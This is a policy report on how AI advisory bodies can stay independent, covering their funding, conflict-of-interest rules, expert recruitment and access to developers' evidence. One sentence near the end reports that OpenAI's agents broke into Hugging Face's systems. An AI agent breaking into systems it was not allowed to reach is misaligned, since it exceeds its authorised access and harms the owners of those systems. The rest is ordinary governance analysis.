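Spending at the National Research Council, the arm that runs the studies, fell by 8% in 2025, to $189 million. Spending on its own work, such as committee meetings and staff, fell by 14%, while spending on grants and fellowships for others rose. Spending from National Science Foundation funds fell by 27% and from NASA funds by 20%, but spending from Energy Department funds rose by 10%. A spokesperson warned that a year's spending partly reflects older awards, so the full effect of the cancellations may show up later. The Academies still ended the year with a surplus of $3.6 million, thanks partly to a hiring freeze,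 larger donations and almost four times as much income from members' dues.

Private money did not fully protect the studies it paid for. Randy Schekman, who chairs one of the Academies' committees, told Zhang that staff shortages had affected even projects funded mostly by philanthropists. He also thought that the Academies' leaders had kept "a low profile" to avoid provoking the administration. If he is right, the threat to funding changed how the Academies behaved even before it was carried out.

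The threat grew in 2026 with the dispute over the climate chapter in the judges' manual. The funding ban that House Republicans had raised in May would be a *debarment*, which is meant to protect the government from contractors who cheat or fail to do the work. In Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies* (2026), the lawyer David Robbins said in September that matters get complicated when "the president weighs in with an apparent conclusion". The official who must base the decision on evidence would already know what the president wanted. In August the Academies had hired a lobbying firm led by Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator, which is a sensible response to the threat but awkward for a body that sells independent advice.

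### Who pays for AI research

An AI panel with independent funding could still be full of people who rely on developers' money. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences for companies that had funded the work. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. In the last five years studied, public or non-profit funders supported 51% of the papers, and 39% named no funder.

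These figures are a minimum. The method misses unacknowledged funding, and counts a paper by a company's own employees only if it names the company as a funder. The sample leaves out NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, and ends in 2022, before the boom that followed ChatGPT. An earlier study got a far higher number by looking at researchers' wider financial ties. It found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with such ties to large technology companies. This wider measure matters more for an advisory body, because a professor whose laboratory gets its computers from Google may write many papers that Google did not pay for.

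Disclosures probably understate researchers' ties to industry. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that one in five prominent papers on social media disclosed industry ties, while half had ties that the researchers could find. When reviewers and editors were included, only about one in five papers was likely to have been independent of industry throughout. The figures may not apply exactly to AI research, because social media companies are unusually reluctant to share data, but several of the same companies build AI models.

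### Foundations with a view on AI risk

Philanthropic funding can make researchers less dependent on AI developers but more dependent on a donor. Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is the largest private funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving has argued for years that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. It gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit, and $55 million in 2019 to start a centre at Georgetown University that advises policymakers on AI and other technologies. Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic and later moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle.

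The foundation's opinion about AI risk can become a financial stake for a researcher whose salary depends on its next grant, because a paper concluding that the risk is negligible might make renewal less likely. Researchers at think tanks that take money from opponents of regulation face the opposite pressure. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is for AI in either camp. It may be weaker than in the drug studies, because those concern companies selling products and a foundation has no product to sell.

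Concentrated funding is a more practical worry. A panel of 40 experts from 30 institutions looks diverse, but if one foundation supports half of those institutions, the foundation has more influence than any single developer would be allowed. Checking members one at a time would not reveal this, so whoever appoints a panel should total each funder's support across the whole membership.

RAND, a research organisation that advises governments, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes one way it handles conflicts of interest. RAND gave the peer reviewers the authors' full disclosures before they read the paper, and asked them whether the interviews, workshops or scoring could have favoured anyone with a stake. The reviewers could therefore act on the disclosures before publication. RAND runs the process itself, though, so outsiders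 have to trust its choice of reviewers.

### What happens when one payer leaves

Suppose an advisory body on AI costs $100 million a year and has $50 million in reserve. Under the first funding rule, the legislature votes on the whole budget every year. Under the second, the government pays half and five developers pay $10 million each, and the government may not pay more than the companies combined. Under the third, the law fixes the budget at $100 million and divides the cost among ten developers according to their revenue, with the largest paying $30 million.

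| Funding rule | Who stops paying | Income left | How long the reserve fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | The legislature | Nothing | Six months |
| Equal shares | One developer | $80 million | Two and a half years |
| Equal shares | The government | $50 million | One year |
| Levy | The largest developer | $100 million | No gap |
| Levy | The legislature, by repealing it | Nothing | Six months |

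Under equal shares, if a developer withholds $10 million, the body loses $20 million, because the government has to cut its own share to match. The rule keeps the government from paying more than half, but it doubles the loss each company can cause. Without the rule, the body would lose only $10 million and the reserve would last five years.

Under the levy, if a developer that owes $30 million leaves the market, the other nine cover its share and their payments rise by 43%. This happens only if the law fixes the total. If the law set a percentage of revenue instead, the body would lose the $30 million, and its income would rise and fall with the revenue of the industry it studies.

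The levy protects the body best from any one company but does not protect it from the legislature. It also gives ten competing companies a common reason to lobby for its repeal.

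## Which conflict-of-interest rules work?

Secure funding protects an advisory body as a whole, but each member still has an employer, and perhaps shares, clients or grants. Disclosure is the mildest way to deal with these stakes, because a member who declares an interest can still take part in everything. Recusal is stricter, because the member must sit out matters that the interest affects. Exclusion keeps a person off the body, and a cooling-off period extends the exclusion for months or years after the stake has ended. Some bodies also make members wait before taking a job in the industry. A waiver relaxes these rules for one person. Balancing members' viewpoints does not address their stakes.

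### How drug advisers voted

The best evidence on financial ties comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts whether to approve particular drugs. Members vote in public and an official reads out their conflicts of interest, so researchers can compare their votes with their conflicts.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) covers all 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. Peter Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for disclosing too little, but anyone could repeat the count from the transcripts. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict. Committee members stepped aside in only 22 cases, about 1%.

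The researchers could analyse a yes-or-no vote from 76 meetings about a specific drug. At 43 of them, at least one voter had a conflict of interest. Excluding the votes of everyone with a conflict made the count less favourable to the drug at 31 of those 43 meetings, more favourable at eight and no different at four. It did not change the overall result at any of them.

Members with a conflict were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues at the same meeting. The link was clearest for members with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker, who might have been expected to vote against the drug. Ties to the maker showed no clear effect, but only 11 meetings could be used to test this. Lurie and colleagues suggested that the FDA might already have screened out the worst ties to makers, or that any tie might reflect sympathy with the industry.

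A small average effect can still decide a close vote. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, just after the study period, advisers who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, while those without conflicts cast 56%. Without the conflicted members' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covers 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Pham-Kanter separated members with ties only to the drug's maker from members who also had ties to its competitors. Members tied only to the maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it that members without ties had. If half of the members without ties supported a drug, about 60% of those tied only to its maker would do so. Members who sat on advisory boards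 only for the maker had five times the odds of members without ties, which would raise support from 50% to 83%. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors did not vote detectably differently from members with no ties.

These studies cannot establish that the money changed anyone's mind. A company is likely to choose advisory board members who already admire its drug, and those doctors might have voted for it anyway. The experiment with forensic psychologists avoided this problem by randomly assigning experts to sides, but nobody assigns consulting contracts that way. Pham-Kanter's result is still a good reason to ask how many companies pay an adviser, as well as how much. An AI evaluator with five competing developers as clients has less to lose by offending one of them than an evaluator with a single client.

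Rules for members also do not cover members of the public who speak at meetings. In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether financial ties affected members' votes, but much more consistent evidence on public speakers. Speakers with such ties had three to six times the odds of testifying in a drug's favour. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a drug's sponsor had flown a speaker to the meeting. The FDA encourages public speakers to declare their interests but does not require it.

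### Does disclosure help?

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. Student estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed what the coins were worth, earning more for accurate guesses. Student advisers examined the jar closely and suggested a value to the estimator. The researchers paid some advisers for the accuracy of the estimator's guess and paid others more the higher the guess was. They told only some estimators that their adviser would gain from a high guess.

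| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess, without disclosure | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, with disclosure | $24 | $18 |

Estimators who knew about the incentive discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But their advisers had raised the suggested value by $4, so the guesses still went up. With disclosure, advisers earned more and estimators earned less. Cain and colleagues gave two explanations. Advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and some also felt freer to exaggerate once the estimator had been warned.

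The advisers in this experiment had no reputation to protect and no colleagues to contradict them. Later experiments gave conflicting results on how much these factors matter. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argued that disclosure worked best in experiments that made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying. Cain has a professional stake in his earlier result, but the point is reasonable. A biased committee member is usually sincere, so colleagues and readers have little idea how much to discount that member's advice.

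Disclosure can work better under some conditions. A follow-up study, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), found that people discounted biased advice more successfully when they saw it beside unbiased advice. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein later found that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, more of them avoided it if they would have to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore do more good before an appointment than after it.

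Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) describes studies of laws that require drug companies to report their payments to doctors. After Massachusetts passed such a law, doctors there prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. A federal law had little effect on the average payment, and companies paid larger sums to fewer doctors.

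The FDA also tightened its disclosure policy in January 2002. For meetings on specific products, the policy called for disclosing the type and value of each conflict and whether it was with the drug's maker or a competitor. Lurie and colleagues found that compliance soon reached at least 94%, but the share of advisers with conflicts and the share who stepped aside barely changed. The policy did not require the FDA to name the competitor, and the share of conflicts for which it did so fell from 54% to 1%.

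A judge or congressional aide can make only limited use of a disclosure that a report's author has consulted for a developer. They can't tell how far the consulting shifted the author's conclusions, just as the estimators couldn't tell how far to correct the advice. The person who appoints the committee can do more with it, by choosing someone else or keeping the author out of certain decisions.

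### Four sets of rules

The US National Academies, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, the European Medicines Agency and US federal committees all collect declarations of interest but act on them differently.

| | A current financial stake | Past ties | How an expert with a conflict can still help | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Normally disqualifies; assets under $15,000 do not count | Members declare the last five years, but these ties do not disqualify | As a full member, if the conflict is "unavoidable" | Conflicts and relevant ties, in the report |
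| WHO's cancer agency | Disqualifies from evaluating the evidence | Recent ones can disqualify | As an "invited specialist" without a vote | Relevant interests, with the list of participants |
| European Medicines Agency | Jobs, consultancies and shares normally disqualify | Restrictions for three years after a job or consultancy | As an "expert witness" outside the deliberations | Every expert's declaration and CV |
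| US federal committees | Requires recusal or a waiver | Can create an "appearance" problem | As a full member, with a waiver | Waivers, but not the members' forms |

The Academies' rules are the easiest for an expert with industry ties to satisfy. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO 2021), a watchdog group, objected to the $15,000 threshold in the policy the Academies adopted that year. Under that threshold, a member of a committee on drugs could own $14,000 of shares in each of ten drug companies without having a conflict. The policy also exempts research funding awarded on merit if the funder does not restrict the research or its publication. This exemption is meant to protect ordinary academic grants, but a scientist who needs the next grant may still be reluctant to offend the company that pays for it.

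POGO's main example came from just before the new policy. In February 2021, a committee of 14 advised Congress not to make drug companies refund the cost of medicine that hospitals throw away because the vials are too large. The Academies had disclosed "unavoidable" conflicts for two members, but POGO found that at least seven others had current or past ties to drug companies that the report did not mention. One was earning $875 an hour as an expert witness in an unrelated lawsuit for Merck, which sells drugs in oversized vials. POGO did not show that these ties changed the recommendation. But the Academies left readers to learn about them from a critic, which damaged the report's legitimacy more than listing them in an appendix would have.

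The Academies also announce proposed members and invite public comments for 20 days. According to POGO, the announcements usually include short biographies but not the candidates' conflicts, so the public comments without the most useful information.

The WHO's cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), classifies substances by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. The preamble to its *Monographs*, which publish these classifications, requires the scientists who make them to have no conflict of interest. Someone with essential knowledge and a conflict can attend as an invited specialist, who can answer questions and join discussions but cannot chair a meeting, draft text that describes or interprets the cancer data, or take part in the classification.

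The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, goes further. Its policy (European Medicines Agency, 2024), in force since May 2025, allows an expert witness with a conflict to give evidence only while the company is in the room, and the witness must leave before the deliberations. Committee members who intend to take a job in the industry must report it at once, even before signing a contract, and the agency stops them from doing any further work for the agency. The cooling-off period covers past jobs, consultancies and work on clinical trials, but an expert who sells shares in a drug company can work on that company's drugs immediately.

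EU court rulings forced the European Medicines Agency to revise its policy on competing interests, according to the agency's *Revised rules on handling of competing interests published*. This supports the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' warning that companies could use experts' conflicts of interest to challenge regulators' decisions. EFA (2025), a European group for patients with allergies and airway diseases, worried that the stricter rules would exclude patients who had advised companies on what a treatment should achieve, since few patients do this work.

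In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a fair balance of viewpoints and public access to meetings. The conflict rules come mainly from a criminal law that bars federal employees, including most outside experts on these committees, from official work that could affect their own financial interests. An agency can waive this rule if its need for the expert's services outweighs the potential conflict, or if the interest is too small to matter. It must also consider appearances, for example when a member has a close relationship with the company under discussion.

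GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) criticised the FDA for not explaining how it applies these rules. The agency withdrew its guidance on financial conflicts in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress required new guidance. The FDA must publish its reasons for each waiver at least 15 days before the meeting. It also let members serve despite the appearance of a conflict 123 times between the 2018 and 2024 budget years, and FDA officials say it generally may not disclose those decisions.

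### The vaccine committee

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the government on who should receive which vaccines. RAPS's *Study disputes claims of rampant conflicts of interest* (2025) reported that he replaced them with his own appointees. Kennedy had said that the committee was "plagued" with conflicts of interest and that 97% of its members had them.

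Two months later, Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025) published figures for 2000 to 2024 in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, using a database of members' disclosures that Kennedy's own department had created. Kanter (then publishing as Pham-Kanter) and Lurie had each studied the drug committees earlier. The average share of voting members reporting a conflict at a meeting fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024, or less than one person per meeting with about 14 voting members present.

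Most of the remaining conflicts were research funding. Since 2016, fewer than 1% of members at a typical meeting had reported a conflict involving personal income, such as consulting fees or shares. These figures rely on what members declared, so they could be too low, but they could also be too high because members sometimes declared past ties that the rules did not count as conflicts.

The 97% figure does not describe the committee Kennedy dismissed, because neither of its suggested sources measured how many members had conflicts in 2025. According to Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted* (2025), the figure distorts a 2009 audit of errors and omissions in forms that advisers across the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention submitted in 2007. Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie instead trace it to a House report from 2000 about a single vaccine.

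Even a much higher rate of conflicts would have been a weak reason to dismiss every member, because members with a current conflict over a product were already expected to stay out of discussions and votes on it. If Kennedy thought that was too lenient, he could have removed only the members with conflicts, or changed the rules and applied them to each person. The evidence does not establish his motive, but it does not support his stated reason for removing all 17 members. Conflict-of-interest rules meant to protect a committee from industry can give a government a pretext for replacing it, especially if officials do not have to make a finding about each member.

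Publishing the declarations let outsiders check the accusation against them within weeks, though it did not save the members. The IPCC and the UN's AI panel would find it harder to answer a similar accusation because neither publishes its members' declarations.

### Does strict exclusion drive out expertise?

Defenders of waivers say that the best experts are often the ones companies want to hire. The FDA hired a consulting firm to test this claim. Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007), in *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, scored 124 regular members on their publications, citations and years of experience. Members with waivers averaged 0.40 on this index, and members without waivers averaged 0.31. Among members with waivers, those with larger conflicts did not score higher.

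The firm then looked for people who could replace 17 of the members with waivers. It found 70 candidates with scores at least as high as the average for members with waivers, but published disclosures suggested that many of them would need waivers too. Nobody asked the candidates whether they would serve. The firm concluded that committees without conflicts might be possible but would be slower and more expensive to assemble. The FDA had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to keep its freedom to grant waivers.

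In the sample, 21% of meeting participants had a waiver. That overstates how often the FDA needed waivers, because the firm chose only meetings with at least one. Congress capped the number of waivers in 2007 and removed the cap in 2012. GAO reports that from 2015 to 2024, the number of waivers each year equaled between zero and almost 4% of the number of participants. The FDA could therefore run its committees with few waivers even when the law allowed more.

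The need for waivers varied widely by subject. Between June 2018 and September 2024, the FDA's cancer drug committee received 24 waivers, while nine other drug committees received none. For the two committees that review opioids, the FDA sent out 496 invitations between 2018 and 2025. Members stepped aside 15 times, and only one received a waiver. Even when few waivers are granted, a committee can lose expertise because members with conflicts don't take part. On the FDA's vaccine committee, about 7% of members were recused from a typical meeting between late 2012 and mid-2024.

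Some evidence suggests that keeping experts out made the advice worse. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that average expertise on drug committees dropped sharply after Congress tightened the rules, and that members voted for approval more often. If the stricter rules caused the change, a reform meant to reduce industry influence gave drug companies more favourable votes. But the drugs under review could also have improved over the same years.

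The National Center for Health Research's *FDA Panels* reports that an institute funded by the former head of the drug company G.D. Searle held a congressional briefing focused on Joseph Golec's earlier report on the subject. This funding link does not make the findings wrong, and they partly agree with the FDA's study, but readers should treat them with the same caution as a drug trial funded by an interested party.

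IARC's arrangement lets a specialist with a conflict explain the data while others decide what it means, which largely avoids having to choose between losing an expert and accepting a conflict. The limits on the specialist's role have to be precise and enforced, because the lawyer excluded as an author of the judges' science manual kept helping with the drafts.

### One researcher under four sets of rules

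Suppose a committee has to decide whether a developer's new AI model needs stronger safeguards. One candidate, who owns no shares in any AI company, tests models at a non-profit evaluator with an income of $10 million a year. The developer gives the evaluator free access to unreleased models and pays it $600,000 a year for testing, 6% of its income. Three of the four bodies were not designed to review AI models, so their rules apply here only by analogy.

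Under the National Academies' policy, the free access might be exempt as research support if the developer awarded it on merit and did not restrict what the evaluator could publish. The testing fees are harder to exempt because the developer is buying a service. The Academies would probably treat the relationship as a conflict. They could leave her out, or appoint her as a full member and state in the report that her conflict was unavoidable.

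IARC's approach would make her an invited specialist. She could tell the committee how the developer's tests work and where they tend to fail, but she could not help decide whether the safeguards were adequate.

The European Medicines Agency's answer would depend on how it classified her employer. Its definition of a drug company includes firms that do contract research or development for one. The EU's rules for its AI panel have no such definition. If the agency treated her employer like one of those contractors, she could not join the committee, though she could appear as an expert witness. If it instead counted her employer as a research organisation and the developer's support as a grant, she could join the committee and vote, but could not lead the assessment of that developer's model.

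US law generally treats an employer's financial interests as the employee's own. A committee member who works for an AI evaluator would therefore need a waiver if the committee's advice could directly affect the evaluator's income, for example by requiring a developer to buy more tests. The public could read that waiver. If the effect was too remote to require one, the agency might still worry about appearances. It could let her take part anyway, and the public might never learn that it had considered the question.

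None of the four limits how much of an employer's income can come from one company. If the developer provided 60% of her employer's income instead of 6%, losing the contract could leave her without a job, yet her formal position might be the same. A US official could consider the difference when deciding on a waiver, provided the form included a question about it.

IARC's approach suits this case best because the committee would get her knowledge without giving her a vote on a client's model. She could still vote on models from developers that do not pay her employer, although a client's rival might object. Like the evaluators' staff on the EU's AI panel, she should also step aside from decisions about compulsory outside testing.

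## How can an advisory body recruit AI experts and check what developers say?

Conflict-of-interest rules are useful only if a body has enough people to choose from. In AI, many of the strongest candidates work for developers. In 2011, new AI PhDs from North American universities were about as likely to go into industry as academia. By 2022, 71% went into industry and 20% into academia, according to Stanford University's *AI Index*.

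Pay is one reason advisory bodies struggle to recruit AI experts. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, while the main US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year. A few very large awards pull up that average, and shares in a private company may end up worth less. Even so, 30 people at that rate would cost $45 million a year, which equals the entire final budget of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in today's dollars, according to Transformer. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million.

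An advisory body cannot match those offers, but it may not need to. Kevin Kosar concedes that congressional agencies won't get people at the cutting edge of AI, but thinks they can hire people who know far more than the average legislator. Much of the work is reading a developer's test report and noticing what the tests could have missed. That takes experience with testing, but not experience training the newest models.

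### Special pay in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute has gone furthest in paying for permanent staff. One of its adverts offers a research scientist £85,000 to £135,000. Another, reproduced in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, offers £145,000, made up of a £68,770 base salary and a £76,230 "technical talent allowance". The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a two-year post in 2026 at £45,505 to £51,465. The jobs may differ in seniority, so this is only a rough comparison.

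The institute also needed to hire faster than the civil service normally allows. Departments usually have to recruit through fair and open competition, which the Civil Service Commission enforces. The commission let the institute's department make more exceptions, as it explains in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In return, the institute had to report regularly on how it used them, and the commission's approvals for senior posts are public. An advisory body that wants similar freedom could accept the same terms, since outsiders would otherwise suspect it of hiring friends.

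The institute advertises that it has recruited senior researchers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. They know how developers work, but some may still own shares in a former employer. A body that hires such people should either ask them to sell the shares or not assign them work involving that company.

### Borrowing experts

Britain's science ministry has also offered people in industry year-long secondments to the public sector. Secondees cost less than permanent experts and bring recent knowledge, but they usually expect to return to their employer. An advisory body can safely ask someone on loan from a developer how engineers train a model, but asking whether that developer's safety tests are adequate creates a conflict of interest, as with the Nvidia engineer asked about chip exports.

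Part-time academics keep their university posts, so they depend less on the advisory body and usually less on developers. But governments keep asking the same few people. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, a critical essay on Yoshua Bengio's roles, points out that in April 2025 the British government planned to give a £720,000 contract, without competition, to Mila, the institute Bengio founded. The government's first reason was his "unique relationship" with the project as chair of the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British research funding programme that funds a project he leads.

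Kahl complains that each role may follow its own rules while nobody checks how the roles fit together. The contract had a sensible purpose, since Mila helps support the report, and a conflict of this kind does not show that anyone favoured Bengio. But a body that asks members only about companies would miss such conflicts, so the declaration form should also cover money from the government that appoints them.

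### Who pays the fellows in Congress?

In the United States, TechCongress places technologists in the offices of members of Congress, and the Horizon Fellowship places people with expertise in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. The host office or agency gets someone who can read a technical paper and answer questions the same day, at little or no cost to its budget.

Critics object that these fellowships often have links to the technology industry, and some also object to philanthropic funding. In 2023 Politico reported that Coefficient Giving was financing Horizon, and quoted critics who feared that its fellows would direct Congress towards catastrophic risks and away from the harms of existing systems. Funding can matter even if fellows take no orders from donors, because whoever designs a programme decides which applicants to accept, and an office with one technical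 adviser may never hear a different view.

Kosar replies that privately funded fellowships are broadly good, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. Legislators can also ignore a fellow's advice, as they can a lobbyist's, and the fellow at least works in their office. Yet Kosar thinks the programmes reveal a weakness, and asked Transformer why Congress was relying on the private sector for brain power "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself".

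The Foundation for American Innovation trains people who already work for Congress or the administration. Their salaries don't depend on the fellowship, so they have less to lose by disagreeing with its funders. But a related programme for senior policymakers includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies, which raises the same question as the judges' seminars about who chooses the teachers. The simplest safeguard for either model is for the host office to publish the fellow's funder and previous employer, and ask for a second opinion when a bill affects either one.

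### Boards made up of company leaders

Governments can recruit senior industry experts as unpaid board members. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security set up an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and pipelines. Thirteen of its 22 members ran companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The others included civil rights leaders, academics, a governor and a mayor.

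That November the department published a framework, written with the board, that suggested voluntary responsibilities for AI developers, cloud providers and infrastructure operators. Two months later the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees. The board's members were dismissed too, although they included the heads of some of the world's most valuable companies.

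President Trump's science council has fewer members from outside industry. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) names 13 members, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen. Daring Fireball's *Appointees to Trump’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) cites *Scientific American*'s count that 12 of the 13 are executives, the exception being the physicist John Martinis. Under President Obama, the same council consisted mostly of university scientists and produced the review of forensic evidence that Eric Lander worked on.

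The members have the technical ability to advise. Martinis has a Nobel Prize, and the National Academy of Engineering's *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) lists Huang, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Lisa Su, who runs the chip company AMD, as members of the academy. But Huang would advise on technology policy while export rules restrict what Nvidia can sell, and Meta and Google would have to obey any rules on frontier models.

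Such a council can tell a president what companies are able and willing to do, but it is poorly suited to judge whether they are doing enough. An aide who cited it to a sceptical committee would persuade few people. The council may have up to 24 members, according to Fortune (2026), so the president could still add evaluators and academics. The EU avoided the difficulty by giving companies their own forum, separate from its scientific panel.

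### When an adviser takes a job with a developer

Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. On 31 July 2026 officials learned that he intended to join Anthropic. They decided he could stay as chair if he stepped aside from decisions that might benefit the company and did not pass on inside information, according to the science minister's letter to MPs, McDonald (2026).

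The public learned of the job on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called it a global lobbying role in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) and said the conflict of interest was clear. She asked whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that Clifford resigned on 6 September, saying he did not want to distract from ARIA's work, but that Onwurah still thought "questions remain".

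Clifford stayed until 6 November under stricter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time, and had to report to the ministry every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Those terms were sensible, but recusal suited the job badly. So much of ARIA's work involves AI that a chair who stepped aside whenever Anthropic might gain would miss many important decisions. Under the European Medicines Agency's rules, a committee member who merely intends to join a company has to stop work at once, whereas Clifford kept his post for five weeks before the public knew.

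US officials also leave government to work for AI developers. Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US government's AI Safety Institute, which had agreements to test developers' models, and she later joined Anthropic. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) is a list of such moves kept for the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government. The list covers one administration, and it cannot show what share of officials left for industry or whether any of them favoured a future employer while in office.

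American law permanently bars former officials from lobbying the government on particular contracts or cases they worked on, and bars senior ones from lobbying their old agency for at least a year. It does not stop them from working for a developer the day after they leave. The Google committee's one-year ban on employment is stronger, but it can cost a specialist a year's income in a field where skills go out of date quickly. A body that wants such a ban could pay people while it lasts, and the expense would be worth it to protect trust in its findings.

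### Three ways to get evidence

Even good experts can be wrong if they see only what a developer chooses to show them. They get evidence from published research, from access that a developer grants voluntarily, or by using a legal power to demand it.

| Source of evidence | Who decides what the experts see | What outsiders can usually check |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | The researchers, who can test any released model | The method, and often the result |
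| Voluntary access | The developer | The conclusion, and whatever evidence the developer lets the experts publish |
| Legal power | A law or a court order | Often little, because the experts must keep the material confidential |

Published research is useful for questions about publicly available models, but it cannot settle questions about unreleased models or how a developer's staff use them internally.

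Britain relies on voluntary access, and no British law requires developers to cooperate. The minister Chris Elmore said in a written answer on 3 December 2026, recorded in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that the AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before their release and has strong relationships with developers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Onwurah's committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

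The EU's AI Office can demand documents, as it did from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, and a court order lets the committee supervising Google read source code. These powers help the experts much more than they help readers, who have to trust the experts because they cannot question them or see the documents.

### What METR could show about Anthropic

The evaluator METR had some of the best voluntary access so far when it assessed how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave company equipment and a workspace to METR's team, which had six members according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude models for free,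 mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. In Anthropic's version of the index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

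Readers cannot check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and its reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to say when Anthropic removed something and whether a finding depended on it, and it used that right to disclose these redactions.

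According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests for information, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore analysed scores that Anthropic had produced. It could ask Anthropic's staff how they got the scores and look for inconsistencies, but it did not rerun the tests.

A reader can follow METR's reasoning about the index and test the released models, but has to trust Anthropic's measurements and METR's scrutiny of them for the scores of unreleased models. The 80% figure is a judgement that rests partly on redacted evidence, so the reader can only decide how much to trust METR. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, had not seen the unredacted version either. She relied on the public text when she argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already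 crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Outside access still revealed information that Anthropic had not published. In August its public risk report stated that AI was not yet speeding up research by a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, considered that more likely too high than too low, and added that exceeding two seemed "plausible". The public statement was accurate but omitted how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that, based on what it expected of future models, it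 had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

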